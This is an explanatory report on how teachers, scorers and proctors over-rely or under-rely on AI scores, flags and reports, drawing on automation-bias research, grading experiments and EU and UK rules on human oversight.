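# Preventing over-reliance on AI scores, flags and reports in schools and testing: interfaces, overrides and training

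## Who relies on AI outputs in schools and testing, and why

Schools, universities and testing bodies use artificial intelligence to score written answers, monitor online exams, estimate whether a student or a chatbot wrote an essay, and draft feedback and reports. Often a person reads the machine's score or warning and decides whether to accept it. That check protects students only if the person can tell a wrong output from a right one and acts on that judgment. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI output when the person could have found the error. Under-reliance, which also harms students, means rejecting or ignoring an output that is right.

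### The reviewers and what reaches them

A reviewer is any person who checks an AI output before or after it affects a student. Classroom teachers review work they assigned, from students they know, and mostly do it alone. Testing bodies employ scorers to rate strangers' responses against a rubric, the written description of what earns each point. Proctors supervise exams, and during an online exam they may watch a list of software alerts instead of a room. Integrity officers handle suspected cheating, and usually see a case only after a teacher or a program has flagged a student.

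These people receive AI outputs as scores, flags or generated reports. A score is a number or grade, such as 4 points out of 6 for an argumentative essay. A flag is an automated notice that a student, script or exam session may need attention, such as an alert that a candidate looked away from the webcam eleven times in ten minutes. A generated report is text about a student or the student's work, such as an end-of-term paragraph telling parents of steady progress in algebra. Each needs a different kind of check. A reviewer can check the essay score by reading the essay against the rubric. The webcam alert doesn't show why the candidate looked away, which may have been to read notes or just to think. The paragraph for parents makes several claims, and a teacher who confirms the first may miss that the fourth is false.

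Grading is still one of the rarer uses of AI among teachers. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) polled 545 American school teachers in April and May 2026. It found that 62% had used AI for their work, and 15% of those users, or about 9% of all teachers, had used it for grading or written feedback. Writing reports or messages to parents was far more common, at 41% of users, or roughly one teacher in four. The margin of error is five points for the whole sample and wider for the subgroup of users, so the grading figure is only precise enough to be read as around a tenth of teachers. International data from 2024 point to a similar share. OECD's *Teaching for today's world* found that around one teacher in three used AI at work, and Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence* found that 26% of teachers who used AI did so to assess or mark.

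Students in some places are much more likely to have their work scored by a computer on a state test than in their own classroom. In Texas, computers score roughly three-quarters of the written responses on state school tests, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*.

### How a machine arrives at a score

Developers trained the scoring engine for the Texas tests, known as STAAR, on human scores. The state gathered 3,000 student responses and put them through two rounds of human scoring, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. Staff also picked example responses for each point on the rubric, according to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide from ESC Region 13, a regional service centre for schools. The engine learns from this material which characteristics of a response go with which human score. On the live test, it assigns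 the score that its sample suggests a human would have given.

A routing rule then determines which outputs go to a human and which stand unreviewed. The Texas Education Agency sends at least 25% of responses to human scorers, whose scores also serve as a running check on the engine. These include responses the engine scored with low confidence and those with condition codes, which mark non-standard answers. This arrangement, in which a machine scores most responses and humans score or check the rest, is called hybrid scoring. It saves a lot of labour. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, according to The Texas Tribune.

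An engine of this sort learns its standard of good writing only from the scores people gave. If the people who scored the sample gave an unusual but excellent essay too low a score, an engine that accurately reproduces their scoring will also score the next one like it too low. Its scores are also less reliable for responses unlike any in the sample.

A teacher can also get a score by pasting an essay into a chatbot. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of general text to produce plausible continuations. It generates a reply piece by piece from the rubric, the essay and an instruction such as "score this from 1 to 6 and explain". The model is not fitted to this teacher's marks unless the prompt includes essays she has already marked. The same essay can get a 4 on one try and a 3 on the next, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random.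 The chatbot generates the explanation in the same way, and it can read just as well when the score is wrong.

Andrew Ho, a Harvard education professor on a committee that advises Texas on its tests, told the Longview News-Journal that people hear "AI scoring" and wrongly picture someone casually asking ChatGPT for a score. The difference matters to a reviewer because a testing agency can measure how often its scoring engine agreed with human scorers on a given question, while a teacher using a chatbot has no such figure for her assignment and class. Some products fall between the two, using a language model that the vendor has adjusted on human-scored essays, so a school has to ask which kind it is buying.

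Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, which is the system's own estimate of how likely the output is to be right. In the Texas system, "right" means that the machine's score matches what a human would give, according to San Antonio Report's coverage of a school board briefing. If 1,000 essays each receive a score with 90% confidence, and the developers have calibrated that number properly, human scorers would agree with about 900 of the scores and differ on about 100, but the screen doesn't show which 100. High confidence also doesn't establish that the students deserved their marks, because the engine can reproduce a blind spot that the original scorers shared and still report high confidence.

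A scoring engine's confidence score is useful for deciding which responses people should score. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) reports that the engine performed poorly on the responses it had marked as low-confidence. The agency's analysts took this as a sign that the threshold was identifying answers that are hard to score and should go to humans. This supports sending those answers to people, but it doesn't show that any individual high-confidence score is correct. A teacher has even less to go on when she asks a chatbot how sure it is. An answer of "95%" is also generated text, and she has no grounds for reading it as how often the chatbot is right until someone has compared such claims with human scores.

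### Bias, complacency and anchoring

An essay that reads smoothly but answers the wrong question might deserve 2 out of 6 under the rubric but get 4 from the scoring software. A teacher who confirms the 4 has over-relied on the software if she had the essay, the rubric and enough time to check the score. If nothing in front of her could have revealed the error, the fault lies with the system or the procedure. A teacher who distrusts the software and lowers a correct 4 to 3 has under-relied on it. The distinction goes back to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on people and automation, which called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse".

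Those terms describe what happened to the output. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, is one of the causes. It can make a reviewer act on wrong advice, as when the teacher notices that the essay never addresses the question, assumes the software allowed for that, and keeps the 4. It can also make a reviewer miss what the machine did not flag. For example, when a plagiarism checker does not flag a copied essay, a teacher who would have recognised the textbook passage may not check for copying. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that researchers found both patterns in aviation and monitoring tasks with older, non-AI automation, and that evidence of automation bias has since accumulated for AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They add that the size and persistence of the bias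 seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

Complacency is a lapse of attention in which a reviewer stops looking closely because the outputs have been fine so far. A scorer who is confirming her hundred-and-fiftieth machine score while answering a supervisor's messages may never notice that the essay is off topic. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate problems. They found that complacency arises when manual work competes with the automated task for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. The review treats the two problems as overlapping, with attention central to both, but the difference has some practical use for schools. A lighter workload might help the scorer, who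 never saw the problem, but more time would not obviously help the teacher, who saw it and explained it away.

Anchoring is the tendency to give a number closer to one already seen. The teacher would have given the off-topic essay a 2 if she hadn't seen the machine's score first, but after seeing its 4, she gives a 3. She has made an override, meaning that she replaced the machine's output with her own, but her mark is still wrong in the machine's direction. Anyone who monitors reviewers by counting overrides would mistake her 3 for independent judgement. A second human marker who can see the first marker's score is exposed to the same effect.

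### Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the human an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, one of which is to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails. She cited vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, she wrote, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

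Stepping in is hard as well, because it takes skill that comes from doing the work and getting feedback on it. Bainbridge worried that the monitors of her day were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, and that their successors would not have those skills. Bengio and colleagues cite a recent parallel in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. That figure should not be applied to essay marking, but a scorer learns what a 3 looks like by rating thousands of essays by hand, and may not learn it by only confirming machine scores.

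Bainbridge argued that if a computer is used because it decides better than a person, the person checking it has no sound basis for overruling it. She called this an impossible task. Her argument applies only partly to grading, because her operators had to judge a running process in real time, while a trained reader can return to an essay and score it from scratch. But a full second reading takes most of the time the machine was meant to save.

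Much of the over-reliance in schools starts because the AI is usually right. Suppose it scores 200 essays and gets 95% of them right, leaving ten wrong. A teacher who carefully reads a random 20 has better than one chance in three of finding no error at all (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 0.36). She would then have some reason to relax, even though all ten errors remain. Bainbridge expected operators to relax in the same way when their equipment had run acceptably for a long period. Bengio and colleagues report that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour, so a clean first batch may do lasting harm.

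Checking also takes time. At four minutes an essay, reading all 200 takes more than thirteen hours, while glancing at each for twenty seconds takes just over one. The best recent evidence on this cause of reliance is an experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, in which 2,784 people labelled material with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. They were not marking students' work, and a teacher who will see the student again may behave differently. But a grading screen imposes the same kind of effort when accepting a score takes one click and changing it requires a written reason.

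Experts tend to advise that a human should stay involved in checking AI scores. At a webinar described in *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing* (Peetz Stephens, 2026), panellists wanted people to compare AI scores with the rubric and look for errors, and Victor Lee of Stanford pointed out that the AI lacks contextual information about students. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open who has time to do the checking and who is responsible for a wrong mark. Few schools have settled these questions. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Malek Ash and Senseman, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public-school teachers, in which 58% said they get no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Among those who do get some, 54% said it neither encourages nor discourages the practice. In the Ipsos poll, only 23% of teachers said their school had a formal policy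 on teachers' use of AI. Without clear guidance, the vendor can rely on the teacher to catch errors while the teacher assumes that somebody tested the product, and nobody catches a wrong score. The surveys don't measure how often this happens, but they show that the conditions for it are common.

A number looks objective. A 4 on a screen looks like a measurement, but it represents a judgement on which two trained scorers might differ by a point. Bengio and colleagues describe a more general cause of over-reliance: people follow wrong advice from an automated system partly because they regard the system as superior to their own judgement. A score alone plausibly has more of this authority than a paragraph of comments, but that is an inference from the general finding.

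### Algorithm aversion

Some reviewers err the other way and show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. People generally forgive a machine's errors less readily than a colleague's, even when the machine makes fewer, and their trust recovers slowly after a visible failure. A teacher who catches the software giving full marks to a nonsense essay may spend the rest of term re-marking essays that it scored correctly. Like automation bias, this aversion is not universal, and the findings are mixed. In some studies, people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, which researchers call algorithm appreciation.

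Disliking AI is not the same as aversion in this sense. In the Ipsos poll, 40% of teachers thought AI's effect on school education was negative and 9% thought it positive. Of those who had used AI-detection software, 48% did not rely on it at all to decide whether work was a student's own. Whether these teachers are under-relying on the software depends on how good it is. In the annotation experiment, people with less favourable attitudes to AI corrected more of the wrong suggestions, but judging their reliance fairly would also require knowing how many right suggestions they changed to wrong ones.

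That second number can easily be larger than the first. In the earlier example of 200 essays with ten wrong scores, suppose a suspicious reviewer corrects six of the ten but also changes 20 of the 190 scores that were right. Four of the original errors remain and she has added 20, so 24 students now have a wrong score, up from ten.

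## How far graders follow a wrong AI score: measures and experiments

Researchers measure reliance on AI advice in several ways, and different measures can lead to different judgments of the same reviewer. The suspicious reviewer in the earlier example accepted four of the ten wrong scores, so her rate of accepting wrong advice is 40%. She wrongly changed 20 of the 190 right scores, so her rate of rejecting right advice is about 11%. A school that only logs her decisions would see that she agreed with the AI on 174 of 200 essays, but this 87% agreement rate doesn't show how often she made either kind of error.

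### Measures of reliance

Both error rates need a comparison with people who saw no advice. Suppose scorers accept the machine's wrong score on 60% of a set of difficult essays. If scorers working alone make the same mistake on 50% of those essays, the machine accounts for only ten of the sixty percentage points. Some medical researchers measure this effect by counting negative consultations, cases in which a person was right alone and switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. This requires recording each person's answer before they see the advice.

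Accepting and rejecting are crude categories for marks on a scale, because a reviewer can move part of the way towards the AI's score. Distance from a benchmark grade is the absolute difference between the final mark and the correct mark, as set by an answer key or expert panel. The teacher who gave a 3 to the off-topic essay that deserved a 2 had a distance of 1. This measures the size of her error but doesn't show whether the AI's score caused it, since a teacher who had never seen the AI's 4 might also have given a 3.

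The weight of advice measures the pull itself:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a teacher privately gives an answer 8 out of 10, then sees that the AI gave it 5, and settles on 7. Her weight of advice is (7 − 8) / (5 − 8), or 1/3, because she moved one of the three points between her score and the AI's. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the AI's score, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it. Whether 1/3 was too much depends on the mark the answer deserved. If it deserved 8, the AI's wrong score led her to mark it one point too low. If it deserved 5, she relied on the AI too little and marked it two points too high.

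*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, cites earlier research showing that it is generally rational to give advice about half the weight when it is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, but that people on average move only about 30% of the way toward the advice. Neither figure is a good target for a school. Averaging two opinions is sensible when both are about equally good, but a reviewer whose job is to catch a machine's mistakes should give the advice almost no weight in some cases and full weight in others.

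The formula is also undefined when the AI's mark equals the teacher's initial mark, and it can give a negative result. If she responds to the AI's 5 by raising her 8 to a 9, her weight is −1/3. To keep every result between 0 and 1, some researchers divide the size of the person's change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. The same teacher then scores 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, which looks like mild reliance on the AI even though she moved away from its mark.

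### The Greek experiment

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on teachers, from a preregistered experiment with 1,339 working teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw one student's answers to an exercise in the teacher's own field, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek, along with a suggested score of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an algorithmic grading system had.

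The researchers kept the AI score at 5 and changed the student's work so that the score was either too harsh or too lenient. In the harsh case, four of the five answer elements were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient case, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. A checklist beside the work marked each element as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could work out the fair grade by counting the correct ones. Each teacher then entered a grade from 0 to 10. The researchers call the distance between this grade and the fair grade the grading fairness gap. A teacher who kept the score of 5 had a gap of 3 in either case.

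| | Harsh case (fair grade 8) | Lenient case (fair grade 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap, score attributed to a colleague | 1.384 | 1.930 |
| Mean gap, score attributed to AI | 1.584 | 1.813 |
| Adjusted effect of the AI label | +0.300 | −0.108 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.104 to 0.496 | −0.627 to 0.412 |
| Teachers | 677 | 662 |

In the harsh case, teachers' final grades were further from the fair grade when they believed the 5 came from an AI rather than a colleague. The paper's headline figure of a 22% larger gap is the adjusted effect divided by the mean gap under the colleague label (0.300 / 1.384). In the lenient case, the label made no detectable difference.

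The effect also appeared stronger among some teachers. In the harsh case it was statistically significant for teachers under 51 (0.463), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.442), humanities teachers (0.533) and those who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.486). It was small and not statistically significant for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those with lower technological literacy. Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, reports that the teachers one would expect to be the most capable users of AI were the least likely to challenge it. Goulas and colleagues are more careful in the paper, noting that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including the one for age, and that readers should treat the differences between groups with caution. An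 effect that is significant in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ, so a school would be wrong to conclude from these results that its older teachers make safer reviewers.

### How much the Greek results support

The 22% depends on statistical adjustment. The unadjusted difference between the two harsh-case averages is 0.20, or 14% of the gap under the colleague label. It rises to 0.264 when the researchers account for county and teaching field, and to 0.300 when they add age, education, earlier grading leniency and other characteristics. Such adjustment is normal, and 0.20 lies well inside the interval around the adjusted estimate, so the figures don't conflict. The unadjusted figure better shows how much further from fair the marks actually were. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given the full 8, a difference of 0.20 would mean that about one extra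 teacher in fifteen kept the 5 because of the label, while an adjusted effect of 0.30 would mean one in ten.

Both figures are small compared with the errors that teachers left uncorrected under either label. The average gap was around 1.5, half the size of the original mistake, even though the answer key was on the screen.

After teachers corrected them, the lenient marks were still further from the fair mark than the harsh ones, whichever label the teachers saw. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers "corrected lenient mistakes equally well", which is true only as a comparison between the labels. On average, teachers gave a student who deserved a 2 a mark nearly two points too high or too low. Goulas and colleagues attribute fairer correction in the lenient case to scepticism about the machine, and at one point say it closed the gap fully, but the mean gap under the AI label was still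 1.813 points. Many teachers may dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10, which could explain the remaining gap.

The experiment can't settle that, because no group graded the work without a suggested score. Such a group would have shown how far teachers depart from the checklist on their own. The design isolates the effect of labelling the score "AI" rather than "colleague", but it can't show how much the suggested 5 skewed grades under both labels. Teachers also didn't give their own grade before seeing the 5, so nobody can calculate their weight of advice.

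The lenient result is also imprecise. Its interval runs from −0.627 to 0.412, which includes effects as large as the one in the harsh case. The claim that direction matters rests on a model that combines both cases, where the reported difference between them is statistically significant. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), the study's public registration from December 2024, planned for 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, and did not mention harsh and lenient errors. It also defined the outcome as closeness to the first grader's mark, but that change matters little because any grade between 5 and 8 that is closer to the 5 is further from the 8. The split by direction matters more because the main finding depends on it, and that finding would be more convincing if a second experiment designed to test the split reproduced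 it.

The evidence for why the label had an effect is weaker than the evidence that it had one. After grading, teachers rated the source of the 5 on its ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and the clarity of its reasoning. The researchers then estimated how much of the label's effect was due to each perception. In the harsh case, they attributed 73% to perceived ability and a little under half to perceived responsibility. These shares total more than 100%, so they must overlap, and teachers who rated a source highly on one quality tended to rate it highly on the others.

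The order of the questions is another problem. Goulas and colleagues put the ratings after the grade so that the ratings would not influence it, but a teacher who has just left a score of 5 unchanged has a motive to rate the source of that score as competent. They describe their analysis as suggestive.

The authors' explanation also seems to conflict with their ratings data. They argue that the AI label made the grader seem more able, which led teachers to leave the harsh mark alone. Yet they also report that teachers rated the colleague's ability above the machine's in both cases, although the difference was smaller in the harsh one. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, the positive figure in their analysis would require the reverse of their second step, with teachers who thought less of the grader leaving the larger gap. Megalokonomou came close to this in an interview for Dolan (2026),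 *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, where she said that distrust had not made teachers more vigilant and that "if anything, it went the other way." The authors suggest that people read harshness as a sign of competence, which might explain why the difference shrank, but teachers still rated the machine lower. The experiment therefore gives a school good reason to worry about harsh AI scores, but little basis for predicting which teachers will defer by asking them whether they trust AI.

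The artificial setting could have pushed the result in either direction. Each teacher graded one invented piece of work, with no deadline, no earlier scores from the same system and no student waiting for the mark. The checklist made the error unusually easy to find, so teachers who left it in place were over-relying on the AI in the strict sense. An ambiguous essay graded with a rubric gives teachers more reason to defer to the AI's score, but also more room to trust their own reading. Respondents were older than Greek teachers generally and more likely to hold a doctorate.

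### Tutors and lay people, with and without AI

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example whether it named the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers. Each participant judged 20 replies in each of five conditions: one without AI, one with only the AI's verdict, and three that added different kinds of explanation to the verdict. The researchers arranged for the verdict to be wrong on four of every 20 replies.

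| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI verdict | Lay people, no AI | Lay people, AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on replies the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| Errors on replies the AI got right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |

Tutors went along with 66% of the AI's wrong verdicts, but tutors without AI got 52% of the same replies wrong. The AI's verdict therefore added about 14 percentage points to the error rate, so the 66% figure alone overstates over-reliance. The replies the AI misjudged were also hard for people, and tutors may have been unable to find some of those errors.

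The same table shows how AI can mislead people and still help them overall. In a batch of 20 replies, a tutor made about 0.58 more mistakes on the four where the AI was wrong (14.4% of 4) and about 0.72 fewer on the 16 where it was right (4.5% of 16), a net reduction of only about 0.14 mistakes. A lay person made 0.88 more mistakes on the four and 1.42 fewer on the 16, a larger net reduction of 0.54, because lay people followed the AI more often in general.

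If tutors responded to right and wrong verdicts at these same rates, a worse AI would lower their accuracy once it was wrong on more than about 24% of replies. This is only a rough guide, because real tutors might notice a system that bad and adjust. Judging whether teachers rely on an AI too much therefore requires knowing how accurate it is on the school's own material.

Tutors rejected more of the AI's correct verdicts than lay people did and accepted fewer of its wrong ones. Chen and colleagues describe this as a contrast between experts and novices, but the tutors' average age was 22 and they were no more accurate than lay people when working alone, so this is weak evidence about examiners with twenty years of practice. The researchers gave everyone correct advice on the first five replies in each condition to keep them from losing confidence in the AI, which probably made them easier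 to mislead afterwards. In every condition, people using the AI averaged below the 80% it scored alone. The study's task, judging a sentence of praise, takes a few seconds and differs from scoring an essay. Written explanations made people rely more on both correct and wrong verdicts, which matters for the design of the scoring screen.

### Studies that report better or faster marking

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, built a scoring system on an open language model and gave its scores and explanations to novice and expert graders of English essays by Chinese high-school students. They report that both groups marked better and faster, that novices came close to the level of experts, and that the system helped most on essays where the model had low confidence. This is evidence that the influence of an AI score is not always harmful, because a novice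 who moves toward an accurate score is relying on it appropriately.

However, this result is an average, and the tutoring experiment shows how much an average can hide. Graders can agree more closely with the benchmark overall while still accepting most of the machine's wrong scores. To detect this, researchers would have to report results separately for the essays that the machine scored wrongly.

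Consistency between markers can also mislead. Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*, had six assessors at an Australian university mark trainee teachers' portfolios, which normally take three to four hours each, with and without AI-drafted feedback. With the drafts, assessors took less time and reported a lower workload. The researchers also reported greater consistency and fairness, but they used different portfolios for the two conditions and say the findings don't establish that the AI caused the changes. Even in a larger study, agreement between assessors who had all read the same draft would be weak evidence of quality, because a wrong draft could pull them all toward the same wrong mark.

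Teachers in ordinary classrooms sometimes resist AI scores. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a pilot of an AI grading platform in which school teachers valued the AI's written comments but questioned the reliability of its scores and did not treat its output as final. Without a benchmark for the work they marked, nobody can tell whether these teachers were catching real errors or rejecting good scores. Any survey in which teachers say they distrust AI grading also leaves this open unless there is a benchmark.

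*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports the annotation experiment, from outside education, that Bengio and colleagues described. Participants who were more skeptical of AI changed more of its correct suggestions to wrong ones, but they also caught enough additional errors to be more accurate overall than the enthusiasts. Their skepticism improved accuracy, unlike that of the reviewer who spoiled 20 good scores. It would help less with a system that was nearly always right, because there would be few errors to catch and many correct outputs to wrongly change.

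The annotation experiment also tested whether accurate early suggestions make reviewers less careful later. The accuracy of the suggestions on the first three screens did not affect how people handled the next seven. But three screens are a short trial, and a teacher who has used a scoring system without trouble for a whole term has had far more time to relax.

### Time pressure: evidence from pathology

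Exam scorers often work to a quota, and teachers mark late at night, but the Greek teachers had no time limit. The pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues did include time pressure. Its 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Like an essay mark, this is an expert judgement on a scale, and specialists often disagree. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's prediction shown. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

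AI help reduced the average error of the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level of tumour cells that a common DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the participant moved to the other side of 25% to agree with the AI. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

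An AI score might likewise bring markers closer to the benchmark on average but still move more candidates to the wrong side of the pass mark than to the right side. A testing body that reports only average error would miss this.

The study's 7% rate of automation bias is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 estimates. Those estimates include cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate must be higher among cases where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. However, participants never repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes might have happened on a second look anyway.

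Harmful changes were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. The resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 points against 19.4, but 19 cases per condition are too few to establish a difference of that size. Reliance on the AI, measured by weight of advice, was also higher with the countdown (0.54 against 0.48), a statistically significant difference. However, this version of the measure counts any change as reliance, even a move away from the AI. A separate regression that accounts for direction also showed more reliance with the countdown. The AI's prediction had a weight of 0.48 in participants' final estimates with the countdown and 0.41 without it, while their own first estimate had a weight of 0.50 with it and 0.57 without. Part of the AI's weight may come from participants looking at the image again, since a second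 careful estimate would tend to move toward the truth, and so toward a reasonably accurate AI, even without the AI's influence.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident during the AI-assisted round relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence after seeing an AI score is therefore poor evidence that she checked it.

Rosbach and colleagues caution that time pressure in a clinic comes from a heavy caseload rather than a countdown, and the same is true of marking. Earlier findings on time pressure are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people predicted students' performance with AI help and stayed closer to the AI's suggestion when they had less time. In other research, people under time pressure relied on automation less. A testing body has some reason to expect that scorers will follow the AI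 more closely under faster quotas, but no estimate of how much more.

### Trials in progress

Two registered trials could fill some of the gaps in the Greek experiment. For the first, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to have about 1,500 teachers grade several short pieces of student work with no AI suggestion, with an AI grade, or with an AI grade plus a one-sentence rationale and some context about the task. Because some of the suggested grades are right and others wrong, the trial can measure how often teachers accept wrong advice and reject right advice, with the teachers who saw no suggestion as a comparison group.

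The other trial uses real handwritten work and a planned sample of 3,000 teachers. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) assign teachers to mark without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, or with an assistant trained to be either fair or harsh. They also vary the student's name, to test whether AI help reduces or enlarges differences in the marks teachers give identical work. Data collection was due to end in January 2026 for the trial on context and in July 2026 for the one on names. Neither registration lists results.

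## Deciding what the human reviewer is for

Teachers in the Greek experiment removed only about half of the average error, even though the answer key was on the screen. Telling reviewers to "check the AI" is therefore too vague to protect students. A school or testing body has to decide which outputs reviewers read, whether they see the AI's score first, and which mistakes they should catch. The law limits that decision in some places but leaves most of it open.

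### What the rules require

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should get, or detect prohibited behaviour during tests. These uses include essay scoring and exam monitoring.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits and to interpret, disregard or reverse its output. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a university, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review (2026),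 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties, and that those for Annex III uses will now apply from 2 December 2027.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and users of AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments to encourage AI literacy, so a school should check the current text before relying on Article 4. Article 26 requires trained overseers either way.

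Data-protection law covers whether a person took part in the decision at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions, such as explicit consent or authorisation by a specific law, require safeguards.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency made an automated decision when it produced a score for a loan applicant, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The reasoning could extend beyond credit to a vendor whose exam scores teachers almost always accept. A university that cited its reviewer as proof that a human decides the marks would then need evidence that the reviewer's judgement affects them.

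If people read only a quarter of the scripts in hybrid scoring, nobody takes part in the individual decisions on the rest. If those scores decided something as important as university admission, a testing body in the EU would probably have to justify them under one of the exceptions in Article 22.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". A person who confirms machine scores without opening the scripts would probably not meet that test, but the Act doesn't specify how much reading is enough. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, took a firmer position in 2024, when it told exam boards that using AI as the sole marker of students' work would not comply with its rules.

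### Green's objection and the four conditions

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argued that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and compared what they expect of people with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer critics by pointing to the human reviewer and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposed that agencies should have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review that case.

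*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a more hopeful account by Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. She must be able to change the outcome (causal power) and know enough to recognise a problem and deal with it (epistemic access). She must also have self-control, which she may lose when she is exhausted, and be motivated to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

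A scorer who confirms machine scores at the end of a long shift could fail all four conditions. She lacks causal power if only a supervisor can change a score, and she lacks epistemic access if she can't open the essay. Fatigue weakens her self-control. If her employer pays her per script and a correction takes three times as long as a confirmation, she also has a reason not to look for errors.

The two positions are compatible. Sterz and colleagues describe when oversight works, while Green objects that organisations rarely have to prove that theirs does. In practice, they disagree about how often a school can meet the conditions, and epistemic access is the hardest to supply. A school can give a reviewer authority by changing a procedure, but it can't enable her to see an error that people generally miss. In the tutoring experiment, tutors working without AI also got wrong about half of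 the replies that the AI got wrong. More authority or motivation would not have helped much with those. For errors like these, Green's remedy is better, and the school should improve the system or not use it.

### What graders do without a defined role

Faas and colleagues also watched people attempt the job in four workshops, each with three participants who had graded before. Two groups were computer science students, and the other two were psychology doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher. Each participant received two exercises with 41 answers each, a sample solution, and the points that OpenAI's o4-mini model had given each answer. The researchers told participants that exam regulations required a human to check the AI's grading, and gave them 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds per answer.

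Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. Afterwards, all four groups called this inefficient. One psychologist knew the job was to oversee the AI but "reverted to old habits" because the answers looked like an exam to be graded. Participants also reported feeling bored, unsupported or useless.

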